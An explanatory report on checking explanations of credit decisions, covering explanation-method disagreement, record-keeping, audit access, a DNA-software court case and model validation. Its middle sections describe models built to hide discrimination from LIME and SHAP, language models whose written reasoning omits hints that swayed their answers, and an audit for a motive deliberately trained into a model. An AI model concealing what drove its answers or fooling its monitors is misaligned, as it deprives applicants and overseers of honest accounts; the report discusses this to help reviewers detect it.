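Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then measured the disagreement, using six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models. Their simplest measure is the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts an input only if it has the same rank in both. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite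 orders for some defendants. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

Two methods can rank inputs differently and both be correct, even for the lender's three-input formula. A method that ranks inputs by the effect of one more unit places job tenure (0.10 per year) above debt (0.03 per percentage point). Shapley values, calculated with the first reference applicant, place debt (0.45) above tenure (0.40). The two methods measure different things, and a reviewer who sees only a bar chart cannot tell which one the software used.

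When explanations of a model conflict, people seem to choose the method they prefer. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as preferring a particular method, or did not know how to choose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This could make explanations less confusing. But agreement is only weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, because two methods with the same weakness can produce the same wrong explanation.

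### Explanations from someone with a stake in the decision

Slack and colleagues demonstrated such a failure by building models that decided purely by race or gender and disguising them so that LIME and SHAP would point to harmless features. The disguise worked because both methods query the model about artificial cases, which often look different from real ones. They tested it on three datasets covering criminal defendants, crime rates in US communities, and German loan applicants.

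LIME ranked a harmless input first in its explanation for every test case in the two crime datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. The simplest disguise against SHAP removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. A variant with two decoy inputs did so in only 67% and 71% of cases in the two crime datasets.

The models designed to hide discrimination from LIME made exactly the same decisions about real cases as the openly discriminatory models. Those designed to hide it from SHAP made the same decisions only 75% to 91% of the time, so the disguise also removed some of the discrimination. The experiment shows that a dishonest lender could disguise a model this way, but it does not measure how many do. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

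Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, in which everyone wants the explanation to be right, from adversarial ones, in which the person explaining has something to lose. A developer looking for bugs is in a cooperative setting, while a bank explaining a loan refusal to a customer who may sue is in an adversarial one. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that several combinations will be defensible, so the bank can use the one that suits it without cheating.

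Their experiments suggest that there are many explanations to choose from. On the German loan data, a common type of opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. When the researchers generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one model and tried them on a second model that had made the same decision, fewer than half still worked. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of a model that had learned from random labels.

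From this they conclude that opaque models generally have no single true reason for a decision, so no explanation can be the correct one. That may go too far for a reviewer's purposes. Once the lender fixes the reference applicant and the scale, A's missed payments contribute exactly 1.0, and anyone can check that figure. A regulator could therefore remove much of the lender's freedom by requiring it to commit in writing to its method, settings and reference data before it makes any decisions, though the lender could still choose a model whose explanations happen to look good.

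They also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, which is part of the case for validation. But Applicant A cannot query the model and has only the explanation, so someone still needs to check whether it is true.

Readable models are not completely safe from manipulation either. Bordt and colleagues expect them to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests them in an adversarial setting. Rudin's scorecards leave a lender less room for manipulation because the scorecard is both the model and its explanation.

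### Reasons that language models write

A lender might instead give the loan file to a language model and ask for a recommendation with reasons. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought. This text reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and a reviewer may take it for one.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask a question with and without a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark about which answer the user prefers. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two such studies, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, in which models frequently followed a hint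 without mentioning it.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) extended the test to 12 openly available reasoning models and collected 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint was acknowledged in the model's preliminary reasoning but not in its final answer. In another 11.8%, it was acknowledged in neither. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases. A lender should keep the preliminary reasoning where the vendor makes it available, because it contains much more than the reasons given to the customer.

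Such percentages depend partly on how the answers are marked. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a similar study, models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases according to one automated marker and 82.6% according to another. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A reviewer who sees a vendor's faithfulness score should ask how the vendor decided what counts as acknowledging a hint.

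Researchers also dispute what it means when a model's chain of thought omits a cue that influenced its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a counterargument by Zaman and Srivastava that the model may leave out the cue because it can write only a limited amount, so its reasoning is incomplete but not misleading. This distinction matters more to scientists who want to know what a chain of thought is than to an applicant whose postcode swayed the recommendation, since the postcode is missing from the reasons either way.

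*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not reach the answer without it. On easier problems, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing, which some researchers call performative reasoning. Assessing a three-line loan application is probably an easy problem for a current model, so a lender cannot assume that the written reasoning affected the model's answer.

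The problem also arises when researchers haven't planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which a model might answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give reasoning for each answer. A reviewer can run a similar test on a loan file by asking which of two applicants is the safer borrower, then asking again with their order swapped.

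### Tools that look inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own account by examining its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. For years, some hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from that ambition to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) described a similar shift at the AI company Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

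One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, a lender that upgrades its language model could get better recommendations but less reliable reasons for them.

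The most readable of the new tools translates activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Closer reconstructions scored better. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

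The descriptions helped in at least one real case, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which an automated auditor looked for a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts using the paper's new tool without the training data, and in less than 3% using other tools. This is a large improvement, but an auditor that misses the motive in at least 85% of attempts cannot certify that a model has no such motive.

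The descriptions can also be false. They sometimes mention details that are not in the text the model was reading, and they may be just as wrong about the model's reasoning, which is much harder for a reviewer to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. In one check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description suggesting that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" and changed the word to "mouse". They converted the difference between the two descriptions back into numbers and added it to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

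Other tools identify individual concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved method for doing this in *Circuits Updates* and ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. A lender could use such tools only if it had the model's activations, which vendors that sell access over the internet do not normally provide. There is also not yet evidence that these tools would help a lender predict a model's decisions. In *Would this change your answer?*, interpretability tools did not improve predictions of how a small open model would behave when its inputs changed.

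### Testing an explanation by changing the inputs

That last experiment includes a test that doesn't require access to a model's internals. A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when its inputs change. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) calls this property simulatability and tests it by having both human users and language models make the predictions.

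A reviewer first has to turn the explanation into a prediction. Suppose the lender tells Applicant A that it refused the loan mainly because of a short time in the current job. The reviewer asks the lender whether A would have got the loan with five years in the job, and writes down the answer before running the model. If the lender says yes, the explanation fails, because the model still refuses the loan, with a default probability of 26%. If the lender had blamed the missed payments and predicted that A would succeed without them, the explanation would have passed, because the default probability falls to 16% and the model approves the loan.

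The lender has to write down its prediction because "main reason" is vague. An input can contribute the most to a decision even if changing it would not reverse the decision, so without a written prediction the lender could defend almost any result.

One applicant is too few, and an intelligent guesser might do well without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) handles this by having the predictor answer twice. A reviewer can adapt the procedure:

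1. Choose 100 refused applications and change one or more inputs in each. Make sure that roughly half the changes reverse the decision, or a person who always guesses "refused" will look skilled.
2. Show a loan officer each original application, the decision and the changed application, and ask what the model will now decide.
3. Add the explanation of the original decision and ask again.
4. Run the model on the changed applications and count the correct predictions from each round.

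Suppose the officer gets 64 predictions right without the explanations and 79 with them. With the explanations, 21 wrong predictions became right and 6 right ones became wrong. If the explanations had no real effect, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so they probably carry information about the model. The reviewer can next examine the 21 predictions that the officer got wrong with the explanations.

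Scores nearly always change a little, so they need a slightly different question. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the question is whether a prediction will be higher, lower or similar, and a change of less than 5% of the original value counts as similar. If A's debt-to-income percentage falls from 45 to 44, the default probability falls from 34.3% to 33.6%, which counts as similar. One more year in the job takes it to 32.1%, which counts as lower.

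The reviewer should also change inputs that the explanation leaves out, which is the most direct way to catch an explanation that is accurate but incomplete. If the lender's network refused someone because of income and missed payments alone, increasing the applicant's distance from a branch should not affect the decision. If it does, the explanation omitted something that mattered, possibly a proxy for postcode.

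Changed applications can be unrealistic, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and a model's behaviour on them reveals little about how it treats real people. They also resemble the artificial cases that Slack and colleagues used to hide discrimination. A careful reviewer therefore repeats the test on pairs of real applicants who are alike except in the input being tested. Such pairs are harder to find and never match perfectly, but a disguised model has to treat them as it treats other real applicants.

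The same approach can test the reasons a language model gives. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors the model called decisive and checks whether its decision changes too. If a model recommends refusing A because of "two recent missed payments", the reviewer deletes them from the file and asks again. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the reviewer should run each version perhaps 20 times. If the model recommends refusal 18 times out of 20 with the original file and 17 times with the edited one, the missed payments were probably not the reason.

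## Keeping records and securing access for reviewers

To rerun Applicant A's application, a reviewer needs the data the lender used and the model that scored it. A year after the decision, the lender may have retrained the model, A may have paid off a debt, and the loan officer may have left. The lender therefore has to save the evidence when it decides, and someone has to give the reviewer permission to see it.

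### What to keep for one decision

The record should let a stranger work out what happened without asking anyone who was there. For any model, it needs:

- the exact version of the model and the cut-off in force that day
- the input data and where each item came from
- the output
- the explanation that the lender showed, with the method and settings behind it
- what the human reviewer did, when, and for what reasons

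A version name such as "credit model 4" is weak evidence of which model produced a score, because someone can change the file and keep the name. A better record is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file. Changing a single weight in the model produces a different string. If a lender saves the hash with each decision, it can later show which file produced the score.

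The origin of each input matters because a stored value can be wrong. If both missed payments recorded for A belong to another customer, rerunning the model on the log entry "missed payments: 2" will reproduce the wrong score. A reviewer who also has the credit bureau's account number can trace the payments to the right person. For training, *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, similarly recommends identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour back to the data.

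With a language model, the lender should also save the whole prompt, including any instructions that its software adds to the loan officer's question. It should keep the model's settings and copies of any documents that the software retrieved and put in the prompt, not just links, because the documents may change. Nor should it rely on people's memories. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York case, an expert witness could not recall what he had asked a chatbot.

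Software can log its own activity automatically, so records are more likely to omit the human part of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs and version numbers is not enough, because many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It looks for a named reviewer, that person's authority, when they must intervene, how they escalate a problem, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

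A log can take its categories for the reviewer's action from the European Commission's *Article 14*, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system. A log that offers only "approved" and "refused" cannot show whether the reviewer agreed with the model.

### What the AI Act requires

Under *Article 11*, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling it and keep the documentation up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include:

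- the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions
- its general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them
- where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible
- accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used
- relevant changes over the system's lifetime

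Small companies may provide this in a simplified form. The Commission can amend the list as technology changes, under a paragraph reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Logs record individual uses of a system, while documentation describes the system itself. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Credit models have no such list, so a vendor could argue that a sparse log complies even if nobody could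 use it to re-examine A's refusal.

*Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Later decisions made with the system do not extend this period. If a vendor launches a system in January 2028 and a lender uses it to refuse someone a loan in December 2037, the vendor's duty to keep the documentation ends a month later.

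The minimum retention period for logs is much shorter. Under Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers have the same duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other financial records. Like those in Article 13, these duties apply to credit models from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

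If a lender keeps logs for only six months, they will be gone when someone complains after a year. The lender could reasonably decide that the "appropriate" period for a five-year loan is much longer, but data protection law also limits how long it may hold personal data. The lender should choose a period, such as the time limit for legal claims, and record why. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since 100,000 decisions at 50 kilobytes each take up five gigabytes. IAPP finds that most mid-sized companies already have retention policies, but often cannot prove that those policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

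### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt ought to produce the same answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites research showing that the answers sometimes differ, even when users also fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

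Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down both times, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

Rounding would do no harm if the computer always added in the same order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab for why the order changes. Servers process several customers' prompts together, and the size of this batch can affect how the computer groups its additions. The answer the lender gets may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

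These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Once one token changes, everything after it can change too. If each token had a 0.1% chance of switching, a 50-token answer would differ from the original about 5% of the time, and a 500-token answer about 39% of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites evidence that longer outputs vary more.

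Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the server. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small open model by making the calculations independent of batch size. This reduced throughput, the amount of text a server can produce in a given time, by about 61.5%. Another project, LLM-42, enforces identical outputs only for the requests that need them, which slows the server less if those requests are few. A lender running its own model could do this for credit decisions alone, but a lender that rents one has no control over the vendor's servers.

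Vendors can also replace a model while keeping its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" to help customers track such changes. The lender should save this fingerprint with each answer, though it will not restore access to a model that the vendor has withdrawn.

The saved answer is the best evidence of what the loan officer saw. Reruns show how stable that answer was. If a reviewer submits applicant A's file 20 times and the model recommends refusal 11 times, the original recommendation was close to a coin toss, which is a good reason to reconsider it. A network that produces only a score is easier to check, because the reviewer can decide in advance to accept any rerun within, say, 0.1 percentage points of the recorded probability.

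### How much a reviewer can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. In the paper, black-box access means access to outputs alone, white-box access means full access to the model's internals, and outside-the-box access means access to information about how the developer built and deployed the model. The table applies these terms to the lender's network.

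| What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer could find |
|---|---|
| Outputs for inputs of their choice | Unequal scores for matched applicants, and errors on past loans |
| Documentation | Design shortcuts, and problems that the vendor found in its own tests |
| Training data | Groups with few past loans, and mislabelled defaults |
| Source code | Mistakes in preparing the data, such as treating a missing job history as zero years |
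| Weights and activations | Signs that the network has learned to represent postcode, and inputs that make it fail |

A reviewer who can see only a model's outputs learns only about the cases they test. Suppose a fault affects one applicant in 10,000. A test of 1,000 random applications has about a 10% chance of including an affected person, and the reviewer would need to test about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A reviewer with access to the code might notice the faulty line on the first day.

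Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Output tests also cannot separate a model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and they reveal little about what caused a failure.

White-box access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Thousands of even-handed answers would not rule this out, but finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's activations would be stronger evidence against it. Casper and colleagues accept that tools for reading activations are imperfect. Much of their evidence also comes from image and language models, so it may not carry over fully to credit scoring.

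*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the strengths of output tests, arguing that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides evidence about the specific system under review. The method works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice, provided the vendor gives auditors the same version that customers use. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. A reviewer of the lender's network could start with outputs and ask for deeper access if the results are hard to explain or the feared failure is too rare to find by testing.

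Developers worry that deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the developer's own servers without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules. When Google lobbied the EU in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

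### Proving that the lender followed its rule

Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues, in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), show how an organisation could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone while keeping the rule secret. The lender could use their method like this:

1. Before it decides any applications, it combines its model file with a long secret random number and publishes the hash. This commits it to the model without revealing it. The random number stops a rival from guessing likely formulas and comparing hashes.
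2. When it decides A's application, it commits to A's data and the result in the same way.
3. It gives A a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the committed model produces this result from the committed data. The proof reveals nothing else about the model.
4. A's adviser checks the proof with ordinary software. If the case goes to court, a judge can order the lender to reveal the model, and the hash will show whether it is the same one.

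Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Code can be hard to analyse, and an organisation may not have used the program it published. Their method solves the second problem, but the organisation has to build it in from the start. The method also uses zero-knowledge proofs, which for a large network take far more computing than the decision itself.

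The method also proves only that the lender followed its rule, which could still be unlawful. If the rule led the lender to refuse A because of another customer's missed payments, A would still receive a valid proof.

### State v. Pickett

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and recovered a revolver and a ski mask. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for conventional analysis, so the State sent the data to a private company, Cybergenetics. Its TrueAllele program identified Pickett as a source of DNA on both items.

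The TrueAllele software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample with how probable it would be if an unrelated person had. Before cross-examining the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, the defence asked for the source code. Perlin said it had about 170,000 lines and would take about eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. The company offered a supervised inspection that allowed only handwritten notes and carried an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The trial judge refused the defence's request.

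In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who faces evidence from novel DNA software and first shows a particular need is entitled to the code and its development records, including bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. Judges should consider whether there is a rational basis for disclosure, how specific the request is, how the court can protect the company's intellectual property, and anything unique to the case.

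The court gave three main reasons why the existing tests were not enough. First, developers or law enforcement laboratories had taken part in the validation studies, Perlin had written six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals, and none of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Second, a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, whereas a laboratory can check a breathalyser against a blood sample. Third, validation had already missed a problem in FST, New York City's own DNA program. Reviewers who obtained its code found an undocumented step that dropped data from the calculation and tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The city had used FST in thousands of prosecutions before phasing it out.

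Eighteen courts had refused access to TrueAllele's code, but the New Jersey Appellate Division gave those rulings little weight because they relied largely on Perlin's testimony and the same studies. It noted that companies routinely disclose code under protective orders in civil cases, and that a federal court's model order for patent disputes contains no automatic fine. The EU's Court of Justice similarly allows a court or regulator to examine an alleged trade secret before deciding what an affected person may see.

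Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reports that two weeks after the ruling, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information. The ruling concerns criminal defendants in New Jersey and the test the state then used for expert evidence. Applicant A's liberty is not at stake, so a civil court might require a stronger reason to order disclosure of the lender's code.

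### The case for asking for performance data

MacKenzie (2026), in *AI Evidence and Due Process*, calls source code "the wrong target" because it does not reveal how well a system works, for whom and within what limits. MacKenzie, a retired judge, would have defendants ask for:

- independent validation on people and conditions like those in their case
- error rates for separate demographic groups
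- the conditions the system was designed for, and whether they were present
- the name and qualifications of the person who reviewed the output

Taylor, Bright and Buckleton (2017), who develop STRmix, a rival to TrueAllele, respond in *A “Source” of Error* to claims that people found errors in STRmix by reading its code. They say every error was found by comparing the program's output with a known result, often one worked out by hand, and that subtle errors are nearly impossible to spot by reading code. The Appellate Division accepted that testing had found STRmix's errors first, although it credited independent code reviewers elsewhere in its opinion. STRmix (2021) published its own corrections to the briefs in *Pickett*.

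Taylor and colleagues nevertheless support confidential access to code, which STRmix has allowed. They say that seeing the output of each step in a calculation is even more useful. In 2025, Criminal Legal News, which is critical of such software, reported in *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* that makers of the most common programs were still unwilling to take part in code reviews.

FST is the best evidence against relying on performance data alone, because it had passed several validation studies. But MacKenzie's argument is stronger for a neural network than for TrueAllele. Programmers wrote TrueAllele's rules into its code, whereas a network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. A's lawyer could read every line of the program that runs the network without learning how the network treats postcodes. The lawyer would do better to start with error rates and matched tests and, if the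 results look wrong, then ask for the code that prepares the data. Banks have a similar problem with models they buy from vendors.

### A minimum record for Applicant A

Suppose the lender refused A on 9 March 2026 using its three-input formula. Its record could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, the file's hash and all four numbers in the formula |
| Cut-off | 20%, with the policy's date and the name of the person who approved it |
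| Inputs | Debt-to-income percentage of 45, from payslips and the credit report; two missed payments, with the bureau's account number; one year in the job, from the employer's letter |
| Output | Log-odds of −0.65, a default probability of 34.3% |
| Explanation shown | Missed payments +1.00, debt +0.45, time in job +0.40, with the reference applicant's details |
| Human review | The officer's name and authority to override; opened at 10:02, refusal confirmed at 10:14 |
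| Reasons | What the officer checked and why they agreed with the model, in their own words |
| Language model, if used | Model name and fingerprint, full prompt, settings, retrieved documents, and the complete answer with any available reasoning |
| Retention | Who may see the record, when the lender will delete it, and why it chose that date |

The lender can test this record by giving it to an employee who had no part in the decision. That person should be able to recalculate the 34.3% in a few minutes, then use the account number to find that the missed payments belong to someone else. If they have to ask the loan officer for any information, the lender should add it to the record.

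## Validating the model independently

A good record lets a reviewer reproduce Applicant A's score, but the score may still be a poor estimate of whether people like A will repay. Validation is meant to check how good the estimate is. SR 26-2, the guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026, describes steps that a lender anywhere could follow.

### Deciding how much checking a model needs

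Validating a large network can take several people months, so a bank first decides which models are worth the effort. The agencies base this on materiality, which combines a model's exposure (how much business depends on its output) with its purpose. A network used to decide €400 million of consumer loans a year is material. If a model forecasts how many customers will visit each branch on a Friday, it probably isn't material, and the bank may only need to list it and watch for changes in how staff use it.

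The agencies treat inherent risk separately from materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. The lender's three-input formula and its 400-input network would be equally material if the lender used them to decide the same loans, but the network carries more inherent risk.

Models can also fail together. If the lender's credit model and fraud model both rely on the same credit bureau, a mistake at the bureau affects both, and a validator who looks at each model alone may miss the connection.

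Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If the business can't wait, the agencies suggest telling users about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely until the validators finish.

### Checking the design

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator asks whether the model's design suits its purpose. For the lender's formula, the validator can do this mostly by reading. They might ask why a tenth year in the same job lowers the log-odds as much as the second, or whether the training data included a recession. The developers should have written down their answers and the alternatives they tried.

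Nobody has a theory of how a network should combine 400 inputs, so the validator has less theory to review. Interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models, the agencies' more practical alternatives, are useful in this case.

To interpret the model, the validator could take a sample of applications, raise the number of missed payments in each from zero to six, and plot the average predicted probability of default. The probability should rise throughout. If it falls between three and four, one possible reason is that the lender used to approve people with four missed payments only if a relative guaranteed the loan, and those loans were usually repaid. The network would then have learned that four missed payments are a good sign, and it would score new applicants without guarantors too favourably.

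For benchmarking, the validator could build a scorecard from the same past loans and read the files where the two models disagree most. This might reveal, for example, that the network treats a blank income field as an income of zero. It would not reveal errors in the loan records, because both models learned from those records.

The agencies do not specify how faithful an interpretability measure has to be, or which measure to trust when two conflict. A validator should therefore test a measure on changed applications before relying on it.

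### A calibration check

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with actual results. Suppose the lender takes 2,000 loans that its formula gave about an 8% chance of default, and counts the defaults a year later. It expects about 160 defaults and finds 196.

Some difference is normal. If the loans default independently, the standard deviation of the number of defaults is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(2,000 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 12.1

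There are 36 more defaults than expected, about 3 standard deviations. If the true rate were 8%, a surplus at least this large would occur about 0.2% of the time. The observed rate is 9.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8.5% to 11.1%.

Borrowers are not quite independent, though. When a large employer closes, many of its workers miss payments together. If any two borrowers' outcomes have a correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation rises to about 21 and the surplus shrinks to 1.7 standard deviations. The number of groups the validator checked also matters. With 20 groups of this kind, there is about a 4% chance that at least one will show such a surplus even if every prediction is right.

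So the validator should investigate before declaring the formula wrong, starting with the count itself. The lender may have changed its definition of default from 90 days late to 60, or loaded some loans twice. If the count is right, the validator can split the loans by date, region, product and source. One split might look like this:

| Source of the loan | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Standard deviations above expected |
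|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 1,500 | 120 | 123 | 0.3 |
| Comparison website | 500 | 40 | 73 | 5.4 |

The formula works for branch customers but underestimates the risk of website customers, perhaps because they type in their own years of employment and nobody checks. The lender could start checking, or stop using the formula for website loans until the developers have fixed it. A difference of 5.4 standard deviations is unlikely to be an accident, but anyone who splits data in enough ways will find an odd group by chance, so the validator should look for the same pattern in later loans.

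If the surplus were spread evenly instead, the lender could recalibrate the formula by changing only its constant. A probability of 8% corresponds to log-odds of −2.44 and 9.8% to −2.22, so the constant would rise by 0.22, from −2.0 to −1.78. The lender would then refuse people whom the old formula scored between about 16.7% and 20%. Applicant A's score without the other customer's missed payments would rise from 16% to about 19%, which is still low enough to get the loan.

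If only the website loans are defaulting more often than predicted, recalibrating the formula for all customers would be a mistake. The predicted total of defaults would be right, but the formula would overstate the risk of every branch customer and still understate the risk of website customers.

The agencies say that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model whose errors persist outside the bank's own thresholds. The bank should set those thresholds before it sees the results. It might decide to investigate when errors reach 2 standard deviations and also limit the model's use when they reach 3.

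Validators also check how well a model ranks people by risk, because good calibration isn't enough. A formula that gave every applicant the lender's average default rate would be well calibrated but useless. Validators often measure ranking with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

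Neither check covers the people the lender refused. The lender could learn something about them by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse for being above the cut-off. If it approved 200 people with an average default probability of 25% and lost €2,000 on each default, the experiment would cost about €100,000 before counting the interest from those who repaid.

### Monitoring after release

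Defaults take months to appear, so the lender also needs earlier warnings. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the people a model scores now with those in its training data:

index = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Suppose 70% of past applicants had no missed payments, 20% had one and 10% had two or more. The shares are now 55%, 25% and 20%. The three terms are 0.036, 0.011 and 0.069, and add up to about 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves a closer look and a value above 0.25 indicates a major shift. The predictions may still be accurate, but the model is scoring a different mix of people from the one it was trained on.

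The Federal Reserve also lists changes in products, clients and market conditions as things to monitor, with the frequency of monitoring depending partly on materiality. A bank can respond quickly to a problem with an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output. For example, the lender could add five percentage points to the default probability of every website applicant. An overlay is easy to forget, so it should have an expiry date.

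### Getting the model changed

In the calibration example, a quarter of the loans come through the website. The head of sales will probably object to restricting these loans, so a validator who reports to the head of sales may decide that 196 defaults are close enough to 160.

Effective challenge, in which independent experts have enough standing to get a model changed, is meant to prevent this. The agencies warn about conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them, but do not require a separate department. In their view, the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on organisational structure. This helps a lender with only three statisticians, who could check each other's models.

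An outsider can judge the validators' independence by checking how many of their findings led to a change, how long each change took, and who overruled the rest. If the validators have approved 40 models in a row without conditions, somebody should ask what they challenged. Internal auditors are well placed to make these checks, because the agencies see the auditors' job as evaluating the whole process without repeating the validation.

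### Validating a purchased model

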